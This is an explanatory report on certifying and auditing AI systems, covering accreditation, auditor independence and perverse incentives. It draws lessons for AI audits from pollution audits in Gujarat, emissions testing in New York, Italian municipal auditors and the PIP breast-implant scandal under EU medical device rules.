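# Third-Party Certification and Auditing of AI Systems: Accreditation, Auditor Independence and Perverse Incentives

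## What third-party conformity assessment is and who checks the assessors

Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, organization or person meets specified requirements. It is third-party assessment when the assessor, the body that does the checking, is independent of both the maker and the buyer. The practice is common outside computing. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the examples of independent laboratories that test children's products against federal safety rules and certifiers that check appliances for the ENERGY STAR efficiency label. Governments are now extending it to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires an outside assessment for some high-risk systems, New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Illinois has passed a law that will require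 audits of the companies building the most capable models.

An outside check is worth little if the assessor is incompetent or cannot risk displeasing the company it is checking. Many countries therefore use accreditation, in which an authorized body formally confirms that an assessor can perform a specific task competently and impartially.

### The chain from requirement to trust

In a hypothetical example, an employer is considering software that reads job applications and recommends applicants for interview. Before buying it, the employer wants to know whether it treats women fairly.

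Before an assessor can check whether the tool treats applicants fairly, somebody has to turn "fairly" into a specific requirement. Suppose a standards committee requires the tool to recommend qualified women at no less than 90% of the rate for qualified men. If it recommends 40 of every 100 qualified men, it must recommend at least 36 of every 100 qualified women. An assessor can check that, provided the committee has also defined "qualified".

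Every later check will miss whatever the requirement leaves out. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the safety of the cord but not the heating element, testing against it cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe, however careful the laboratory. Likewise, checks against a hiring requirement that covers sex but not age will miss age discrimination. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group of academics, companies and auditors argues that governments should set the objectives, because standards committees are the wrong place to decide what society wants from AI.

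The developer then hires an assessor, which runs the tool on a set of applications, reviews the results and issues a certificate if it decides the tool meets the requirement. Afterwards the assessor repeats some of the checks at intervals (called surveillance) and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the tool stops complying.

The employer has probably never heard of this assessor, so it needs an accreditation body to check that the assessor is competent. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). According to its *Gain accreditation*, UKAS publishes the exact scope of each accreditation, makes a first surveillance visit after six months, confirms the accreditation every year and does a full reassessment every fourth year. The scope matters because an assessor accredited to test kettles has not shown UKAS that it can measure bias in hiring software.

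*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the EU, private assessors do the checking, and a single non-profit national accreditation body with public authority assesses and monitors them. Great Britain kept the underlying EU regulation after Brexit, according to the UK government's *Conformity assessment and accreditation*. The United States has no single equivalent, and ANSI, which coordinates American standards work, lists several accreditation bodies. Under the International Organization for Standardization's definition (ISO, 2020), an accreditor's authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance, so an accredited certificate does not always have state backing.

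Accreditors declare their own compliance with a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditors from elsewhere evaluate them against it. Since January 1, 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run the worldwide recognition arrangement based on these peer evaluations. It took over from two older bodies, according to the IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Oversight of accreditors therefore depends partly on other accreditors, and all of them benefit when other countries accept their certificates.

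### Who does the checking, and how

In first-party assessment, the developer checks its own tool. An assessment by a hired consultant is still first-party if the consultant works under the developer's control, so an outside firm's name on a report doesn't show that the assessment was third-party. Second-party assessment is done by someone with an interest in using the tool, such as an employer, and ISO also includes regulators and consumer groups in this category. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the tool. Jacobs and colleagues show that the AI Act relies on first-party assessment for hiring systems, which providers check through their own internal control. The Act gives no role in these checks to a notified body, which is an assessor that an EU member state has designated for legally required checks.

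ISO's definition of a third party doesn't cover who pays the assessor. ISO treats independence (freedom from another organization's control) as separate from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). An assessor with no ownership link to the developer can still want the tool to pass, in order to win next year's contract. In the fuller sense, auditor independence means freedom from any financial, personal or commercial tie that gives the auditor a reason to favor one result.

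Assessment takes several forms. Testing measures a characteristic by a set procedure. For example, the assessor feeds the hiring tool 10,000 applications and computes the recommendation rates. Inspection is an examination that can rely on professional judgment, as when a specialist looks at the tool in one employer's office and judges whether recruiters can realistically overrule it. An audit gathers records and other information and compares them with requirements fixed in advance, such as a requirement that the developer investigate the complaints it receives. Certification is the third party's formal statement, after reviewing evidence from such work, that the tool meets the requirements. ISO notes that this statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

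People in AI use these words less strictly. For example, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a "technical audit" that involves testing a model's performance. Anyone reading an AI audit report therefore has to check what the auditor did.

### Four things an assessor can examine

| What the assessor examines | A question about the hiring tool | What a good result leaves open |
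|---|---|---|
| The model | Does the scoring model rate equally qualified men and women alike on test applications? | How employers use the scores |
| The system in use | Do recruiters at one employer interview men and women at similar rates when they work with the tool? | Whether the same holds at another employer |
| The organization's processes | Does the developer check every update for bias and act on complaints? | Whether the tool is biased |
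| Compliance with the developer's own promises | Did the developer run the quarterly tests it promised its customers? | Whether quarterly tests are enough |

An assessor can check the promises in the last row, since ISO includes claims among the things that can be assessed. For frontier developers, the companies at the leading edge of AI, the most important promises are in the safety framework, a document each developer publishes on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

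Processes are much easier to certify than models. Kuch and Kirmes, who work at the German accreditation body, argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI largely exist but that agreed measures are missing. No standard sets how much bias in a dataset is acceptable or when a model counts as robust. They therefore expect assessors to evaluate complex models such as deep neural networks indirectly, through monitoring and the developer's management system. They call certificates for such management systems "the only trust anchor available".

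This is partly right, since good processes can catch failures for which nobody has yet written a test. But a management-system certificate confirms only that an organization follows defined processes, not that a given product is safe. If Kuch and Kirmes are right, buyers of the least understood systems will be relying on evidence about the organization's processes rather than about the system itself.

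### Standards for the assessors

Assessors work to standards of their own, the ISO/IEC 17000 series. These govern how an assessor must operate and contain no requirements for AI systems. The main ones are:

- **ISO/IEC 17020**, for inspection bodies. In the edition of March 2026, ISO (2026) cut the categories of independence from three to two.
- **ISO/IEC 17021-1**, which ISO (2015) wrote for bodies that audit and certify management systems. Certificates for AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 fall here, with extra rules for their certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006.
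- **ISO/IEC 17025**, for testing and calibration laboratories.
- **ISO/IEC 17065**, for bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO (2026) had a new edition at the final-draft stage in 2026.

An assessor might need more than one standard. To certify the hiring tool as a product, it would follow ISO/IEC 17065, and it could rely on bias tests from a laboratory that follows ISO/IEC 17025.

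### What accreditation establishes

Accreditation establishes that an assessor had the competence, impartiality and consistent methods to do a specific kind of work when the accreditor checked. An accredited assessor can still issue an incorrect certificate, or correctly apply a badly chosen requirement.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, on the 2017 London fire that killed 72 people, examined certificates that two bodies had issued for cladding and insulation products. It found that such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool" by the time of the tower's refurbishment. The inquiry also examined how UKAS had monitored the assessors. The BMTA's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry report learnings for the TIC sector* (2024), a trade association's summary of the findings, reports that UKAS relied heavily on accredited organizations to report their own weaknesses, and that flaws in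 its assessments of two of the bodies persisted even after the fire. It also reports that the most UKAS could do to an offender was suspend or withdraw accreditation. This is a limited threat because accreditation is voluntary, and a certifier can do without it if its customers do not mind.

One response would be to have the state do the certifying. The inquiry recommended bringing the construction industry's regulatory functions under a single regulator. In the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), ministers accepted this in principle but excluded product testing and certification from the regulator's role, arguing that certifying would create a new conflict of interest inside the regulator. A regulator that has approved a product has some reason to defend the approval. Ministers chose instead to strengthen oversight of the private assessors.

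Accreditation barely exists yet for much of AI assurance. In 2025 the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and called the quality of what they sell "unclear". Certifications of competence in AI assurance were available, but no UKAS-accredited organization offered them. The government judged the market too immature for accreditation to do much good in the near term, partly because few standards existed to accredit against. It decided to start with professional qualifications for individuals.

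### Quality, independence and low burden

People who design these schemes want assessments that find real problems, assessors with no stake in the result, and a process cheap and quick enough for companies to use. Each aim makes the others harder to achieve.

Quality conflicts with independence because the best-informed experts have often worked for the developers. The person who knows most about how hiring models go wrong may have spent five years building one. An assessor that hires her may have her judging former colleagues, but if the rules exclude her, it has to send someone who knows less. There are already too few people who understand both AI and certification, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's group, and the UK government reports that outside assessors often lack insight into how developers build their systems.

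Independence also costs money. Accredia (2020), the Italian accreditation body, bars certifiers of management systems from selling advice on management systems, even in areas outside their accreditation, because they could end up assessing their own work. The rule is sensible, but a developer whose hiring tool fails an audit has to find and pay a second firm for advice on how to fix it.

The conflict between the quality of an assessment and its burden is mostly about time. Certifying security products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey cited by the UK government, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A developer that updates its hiring tool every month would have replaced the certified version several times before the certificate arrived. Accrediting assessors involves the same trade-off. The Responsible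 Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) warns that too high a bar for accreditation could keep out new firms with better methods. World Trade Organization rules also limit the burden, as Carnahan and Phelps explain, by forbidding governments to apply assessment procedures to imports more strictly than adequate confidence requires.

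It is unclear whether any arrangement can deliver all three at once, or which one a government should give up first when the risks are large.

### Two incentive problems

Assessors have a reason to please the developer, who usually chooses them and pays their fee. Suppose three accredited assessors compete for the hiring tool and one has a reputation for passing almost everything. The developer can pick that one, which is called auditor shopping, and the other two learn that strictness loses them business. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit calls the result a "race to the bottom". It also hurts honest certifiers, because buyers cannot tell whose certificates are reliable. The accreditor Accredia describes paying clients as a potential threat to impartiality, especially when a certifier depends on one or a few clients, and its remedies include closer surveillance. Jacobs and colleagues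 note that scholars have criticized the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. Closer supervision is enough only if an assessor stands to lose more from a false report than from an angry client. Economists have stated this condition formally and tested it on pollution auditors in India.

Even with a scrupulous assessor, certification can also give the developer a perverse incentive, a reward that leads people to act against the purpose of the rule that created it. Certificates are becoming commercially useful. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence, insurers weigh it in coverage decisions and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group points out that nobody will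 invest in building up certification without some such demand. But a developer that needs a certificate to close a sale has a reason to pursue the certificate instead of the fairness it is meant to show. It might tune the hiring tool to the kind of applications the assessor uses for testing, or get a certificate for one job category and advertise it as covering them all.

A related worry is adverse selection, where the developers who most need to look trustworthy tend to be the ones who seek certification. A developer whose tool has a good record with employers may see no point in paying for a certificate, while one with a string of complaints may apply at once.

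## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Audit reports alone rarely show whether auditors favor the companies that pay them, because nobody knows what an honest auditor would have written. To get around this, Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues sent a second team to remeasure what auditors had measured at plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the two-year randomized trial, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and the rest had to accept an auditor drawn at random.

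### The old system

Gujarat's High Court set up the audits in 1996 because inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, did not seem to enforce pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler stack, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

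The audit system had safeguards, but hardly anyone trusted the results. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the regulator reviewed the reports mostly as a formality, and industry asked the High Court to scrap the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up.

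Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the readings they reported. Plants in the trial's control group paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but visiting a textile plant and properly analyzing its samples cost around 40,000. In interviews before the trial, auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

### What the trial changed

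The trial covered all 473 plants that fell under this part of the audit scheme in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and leave a small margin.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds of these back-checks but not the dates.
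- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured a sample of control plants. They gave the auditors no warning, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules.

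### What happened to the reports and the pollution

The legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants met this limit, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that shows compliance without attracting attention. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range.

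The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors who only wanted to make their clients look good would have reported those readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to take a measurement, even when the true reading was very low. Some of the false reporting may therefore have been a way to avoid the work of measuring.

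Across all pollutants, control auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, however. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

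The treatment plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty control plants, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They argue against the cap because those plants also had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

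The share of readings within the limit barely changed because the cleanup happened at the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50%. Honest audits seem to have changed behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

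Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive".

### When a false pass pays

A simple inequality describes the auditor's choice. Let G be the future business that a false pass secures, p the chance that somebody detects it, and L what the auditor then loses in fines, certification and other clients. For an auditor that cares only about money, a false pass pays when

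G > p × L

Suppose the client's future business is worth $50,000, the chance of detection is 2% and the penalty is $1 million. The expected penalty for lying is $20,000, so lying leaves the auditor $30,000 better off on average. The auditor breaks even at a 5% chance of detection, and at 10% the expected penalty is $100,000, so honesty is the better choice.

A regulator could instead leave detection at 2% and raise the penalty, but the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million, and a small audit firm cannot pay more than it has. This is a reason to check more often rather than only raise the penalty.

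Random assignment lowers G, the other side of the inequality. If a lottery picks next year's auditor regardless of this year's result, a false pass wins the auditor no repeat business. G falls toward zero, and even a 2% chance of detection is enough to deter a false pass. G may not reach zero, because the plant can still offer a bribe.

The inequality leaves out the money an auditor saves by not doing the work. In Gujarat, collecting and analyzing the samples cost around 20,000 rupees per audit. An auditor with no interest in pleasing the plant could still invent the readings and keep that money. This is one reason why Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other:

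| Change | Effect on the auditor's choice | Weakness if it is the only change |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | G falls toward zero | If the fee is below cost, auditors still skip measurements |
| Flat fee from a central pool | The fee no longer depends on the result | Plants can still choose a lenient auditor |
| Back-checks | p rises | A reputation for leniency still attracts clients |
| Pay for accuracy | An inaccurate reading costs the auditor money | There is no measure of accuracy without back-checks |

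### Competition among car testers in New York

If clients keep the right to choose, adding more auditors could make auditor shopping worse.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect in 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 facilities in New York State. Most of the testers were private businesses such as repair shops, car dealers and gas stations. The state fixed the price of a test, so facilities had to attract customers in other ways, such as by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the following year.

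Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of tests ended in failure, so the researchers estimated that one more competitor meant about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

Crowded areas differ from quiet ones in many ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for more specific signs of cheating. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more facilities nearby. Among the other facilities, the effect of nearby competitors on leniency appeared in cars from before model year 2001, for which the rules made it easier to pass a faulty car by clearing its stored fault codes. It was close to zero in newer cars. The effect was several times as large at recently opened facilities, which had few loyal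 customers, as at established ones.

This evidence is weaker than a randomized trial, and Bennett and colleagues say they cannot definitively call the relationship causal. But all of these patterns would be unlikely to occur together without some competition for lenient results. The state was also policing testers. In 2010 it ran nearly 7,000 open and covert audits of them, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109.

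This is a reason for caution about AI policies that aim mainly to enlarge the market for audits. More auditors would add capacity, but also more room for auditor shopping. Keeping the market small is not a reliable solution either. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but they point out that recent US experience, including the failures of credit rating agencies, shows that this is not enough without oversight.

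### Which part of the reform mattered

The Gujarat trial cannot show which of the four changes caused its effects, because every treated plant received all four and the sample was too small to test each separately. The timing gives some hints. Reported pollution at treated plants fell through the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at control plants after a back-check showed them that their reports on those plants could be checked too.

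A 2011 reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of assigning auditors at random. Mayors used to choose the auditors who oversee municipal budgets, but the reform replaced their choice with a random draw as existing terms ended between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched early with towns that switched later. The share of auditors who got a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, and the extra money came from better collection of property tax rather than spending cuts.

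She also found suggestive evidence that the reform had a larger effect in towns where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could still hope for reappointment. This fits the inequality, since those auditors had the most future business to protect. However, the reform also introduced minimum experience requirements, which may explain part of the effect, and healthier budgets are only indirect evidence of more honest auditing.

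Reforms like these can take years to implement and can be reversed. Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but did not implement them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that funded the trial. In Italy, large municipalities regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committee in 2019.

India has since adopted random assignment nationally, in rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also include audits assigned by a project's owner among the auditors' tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. If owners can pick their auditors for some of this work, those auditors will again depend on them for future business.

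### How far this carries over to AI

In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same pollutant at the same outlet, typically ten days later, and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI audits could be checked in a similar way. For example, a second auditor could run the hiring tool from the previous section on the same 10,000 applications and recompute the recommendation rates. The comparison might be more reliable than with smoke, because a saved copy of a model does not change from week to week. The developer would have to keep the version the first auditor tested and give the second auditor access to it.

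Cheap remeasurement mostly fails as a check on audits of frontier developers. If one auditor concludes that a company's safeguards against misuse of its model are adequate and a second auditor disagrees, this doesn't show that the first one lied, because settling the matter would require the agreed measures that Kuch and Kirmes found missing. Without them, the chance of catching a dishonest judgment will be low, so by the inequality the penalty would have to be very large to deter one.

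A regulator could still back-check the factual parts of such an audit, including whether the auditor ran the tests it describes and whether a second run gives the same scores. This would achieve less than the Gujarat back-checks did, but it would be worth doing, because many of the auditors in Gujarat had apparently not taken the measurements at all, and a check of this kind would have exposed them.

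Random assignment does not require a measurement that can be checked, so it might work where back-checks don't. Vannutelli contrasts pollution reports, which are easy to back-check, with the work of Italy's municipal auditors, who advise on and monitor a whole budget over three years. Random assignment still seems to have helped in Italy.

The Gujarat trial tested its reforms together, which matters to anyone who wants to copy only some of them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which proposes a design for AI auditing, describes significant benefits from having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or from paying auditors out of a central fund. The trial supports doing both, along with back-checks. It provides no direct evidence for a central fund alone, which would still let companies shop for an auditor.

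The biggest difference is the supply of auditors. The trial could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and more of them volunteered than it needed. A similar supply may be achievable for hiring tools, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small pool of technical experts at the frontier, many of whom hold equity in the companies that need auditing. Excluding everyone with equity could leave too few qualified people, and choosing at random among two or three firms with known ties to the developer would not achieve much.

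Random assignment also leaves the incentive from equity in place, because it removes only the part of G that comes from repeat business. Suppose an auditor owns $500,000 of shares in the developer and expects a damning report to cut their value by 10%. Even if a lottery assigned the job, the auditor has the same $50,000 incentive to lie as in the earlier example. A lottery would therefore have to come with rules on shareholdings, and probably on later employment. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that the shortage of experts may call for alternative safeguards, but that auditors should justify and prominently disclose any departure from normal independence rules.

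Auditors would also need longer to learn how to audit a frontier AI developer than to learn how to do a day of sampling at a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is costly. But a long assignment also gives the auditor more time to grow close to the people it is checking. Italy's randomly drawn auditors serve three-year terms with almost no chance of reappointment, which may be a reasonable compromise for AI as well.

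## Medical devices in Europe: a certification failure, stricter rules and a shortage of assessors

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used industrial silicone in its breast implants for several years while it held approval from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution directly, TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to test the implants. The European Union later wrote much stricter rules for medical devices and for the notified bodies that assess them. It has since postponed the deadlines several times, partly because assessors and manufacturers could not keep up.

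### What TÜV Rheinland checked

A 1993 EU directive let PIP choose its own notified body. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), in a patient's case against TÜV Rheinland, sets out what the directive required of that body.

TÜV Rheinland had to visit the factory and audit PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. If the system followed the relevant harmonized standards, which are European technical standards, TÜV Rheinland had to presume that it met the matching legal requirements. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine a design dossier, in which PIP described the product. It then had to return periodically to check that PIP was still following its own system. The directive allowed but did not require notified bodies to make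 unannounced visits and run tests.

Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) says that this went against what the notified body had approved and harmed thousands of women worldwide.

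TÜV Rheinland could therefore have been right about the design in the dossier, because PIP was selling implants that didn't match it. Elisabeth Schmitt, the patient in the court case, argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the switch. An auditor can compare purchases with sales in an afternoon, without a laboratory. For example, a company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each needing 300 grams of approved silicone, should have bought about 30 tonnes. If it has invoices for only 10 tonnes, the auditor has reason to ask why.

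Advance notice mattered because a company that knows the date of a visit can remove unapproved material from the factory floor and tidy its records. Announced visits can still catch honest mistakes, such as a badly calibrated machine that nobody has noticed, but they are a poor way to catch fraud. Gujarat's back-checks avoided this problem because they were unannounced.

### Whether patients could sue the auditor

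PIP became insolvent, so Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She lost in two German courts. The appeal court held that certification served only to meet the conditions for selling a device, not to protect patients. It also held that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive meant.

The Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through business records. But they did have to act with due diligence, and to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court also disagreed with the German appeal court and said the purpose of notified bodies' work was to protect the people who end up using the device. However, whether those people could claim damages from a careless notified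 body would depend on national law. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the court did not think this gave patients a right to compensation.

This rule may discourage auditors from looking hard, because their duty to investigate begins only when they have evidence of a problem, and they are unlikely to find that evidence if they never check the invoices. The general duty of due diligence limits this weakness, but a patient would still have to persuade a court that a careful auditor would have checked them. According to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*, the judgment also created uncertainty about whether notified bodies needed to carry out unannounced audits.

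French and German courts have treated patients' claims differently. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. That was a first-instance ruling, open to appeal. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice later rejected claims based on the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland, as Winau, Kaiser and colleagues explain in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*. German law sometimes extends a contract's protection to outsiders, but only if the party buying the service has an interest in protecting them. The court thought that a manufacturer hires a notified body to get its product onto the market, and that this was not enough to assume the manufacturer also meant to give patients rights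 against the assessor. Claims in tort (for wrongful harm outside a contract) follow separate rules, so the contract ruling did not settle whether a patient could win in tort.

In the inequality from the Gujarat section, the auditor's loss from a false pass depends partly on where the victims live. If 1,000 patients each have a valid claim for €40,000, a careless certificate could cost the auditor €40 million. If the same patients live in a country whose courts reject the claims, the auditor loses its reputation and perhaps its designation, but pays no damages. Winau and colleagues studied the 2021 draft of the AI Act with this case in mind and found that the draft also left the liability of AI assessors to national law. The only fines it expressly set for notified bodies were for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, though member states could add other penalties.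 They conclude from a game-theoretic analysis that sanctions affect whether a market in assessments will promote safety.

### Stricter rules for assessors

Besides the implants, the European Commission cites problems with metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes. It also says that notified bodies under the old directives differed widely in how deeply they examined manufacturers' clinical evidence and in how much they used unannounced inspections and product checks. Notified bodies acknowledged these differences themselves.

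Manufacturers could choose among these bodies, and a certificate from even the most lenient one was valid across the EU. This made it possible to shop for a lenient auditor, but nothing in the court's account suggests that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for that reason.

The EU responded by supervising the assessors more closely. In 2013 it introduced clearer binding rules on how member states designate and monitor notified bodies. It also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a notified body together with its national authority. These outside experts have less reason than the national authority to be lenient with a local firm that brings in fees from abroad.

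Under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which went further, every notified body had to apply for designation again under tougher requirements, and manufacturers had to supply stronger clinical evidence. The regulation also made unannounced visits mandatory rather than optional. A notified body must now make one at random at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. At that minimum rate, a two-year fraud would have roughly a 40% chance of coinciding with a visit. Detection would still be far from certain, but this is much better than eight visits announced in advance.

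The European reform made it more likely that somebody would catch a bad device or a bad assessor, but it did not change the assessors' interest in keeping their clients, because manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. Gujarat's reform changed both the chance of detection and the auditors' incentives.

### The cost in time

The regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Notified bodies that had regained their designation then had to certify new devices and recertify those already on sale.

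The Commission pays for a regular survey of how notified bodies are coping. Every notified body replied to the latest round, whose results are in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The table counts applications and certificates since the new system began. The number of notified bodies includes those designated under a sister regulation on diagnostic tests, such as blood tests for HIV.

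| Date | Notified bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 39 | 13,177 | 3,899 |
| October 2023 | 41 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 51 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| October 2025 | 52 | 33,175 | 17,549 |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable, so the difference between them, 15,600, isn't the size of the backlog. The applications include refused and withdrawn ones, as well as 7,367 requests to change an existing certificate, and one application can lead to several certificates. About 40% of the certificates went to manufacturers for something other than a first certificate.

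In the year to October 2025, notified bodies issued about 7,000 certificates, up from about 4,900 the year before. Only one more body had joined the system, so most of the increase must have come from existing bodies. Manufacturers filed about 5,100 applications over the same year, so assessors may have started to catch up.

Certification still takes a long time. Among notified bodies that had issued certificates for quality systems alone, 59% reported that a new one took 13 to 18 months, and a third reported 6 to 12 months. When the certificate also covered a product, 53% reported 13 to 18 months and another 36% reported longer. These times are measured from when the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract, and reaching a contract adds at least two months in about a third of cases.

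A shortage of assessors explains only part of the delay. Only 14 of the 51 notified bodies designated for medical devices said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete, so manufacturers also cause some of the delay. Notified bodies cited a lack of resources in only 26 refusals, though this number probably understates the shortage, because a busy body can make a client wait instead of refusing. The most common reason, cited in 229 refusals, was that the body was not authorised to assess that type of device. Some of those manufacturers may have applied to the wrong body, but it could also be that assessors for certain devices are hard to find.

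The EU has coped mainly by extending deadlines. Devices certified under the old directives can stay on the market until December 2027 if they are high-risk and December 2028 if medium-risk, provided their manufacturers meet certain conditions. So for more than a decade after the regulation became law, patients could still receive devices that nobody had assessed against it.

Supply shortages and withdrawals of critical devices still emerged once the new rules applied, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June that gives no count. The European Commission says the risk was greatest for niche devices and those for small groups of patients. This makes sense, because a manufacturer has to spread the cost of certification over its sales. A €200,000 certificate adds €2 to the cost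 of each device if the manufacturer sells 100,000, but €1,000 if it sells 200.

### The plan to simplify the rules

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed to loosen the regulation. The proposal would set time limits for assessments (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025) and end the requirement that manufacturers renew certificates every five years (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). Notified bodies would have more freedom to decide how and how often they audit, and their involvement would depend more on a device's risk.

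The proposal would also tighten supervision of the assessors. Joint teams would help monitor notified bodies, although the Council of the European Union reports that several governments worry about the cost.

Several governments also question the plan for fees, under which micro and small manufacturers would pay less for assessment and the Commission could set the level and structure of fees. Fixed fees have the advantage of stopping assessors from competing on price. But a discounted fee that does not cover a notified body's costs would, like Gujarat's low audit fees, give the body a reason to do less work for small manufacturers, which may have the least experience of the rules.

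The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) says that the full Parliament was due to vote the same month. The member states adopted their position in the Council on December 8, and Parliament and the Council have to agree on a common text.

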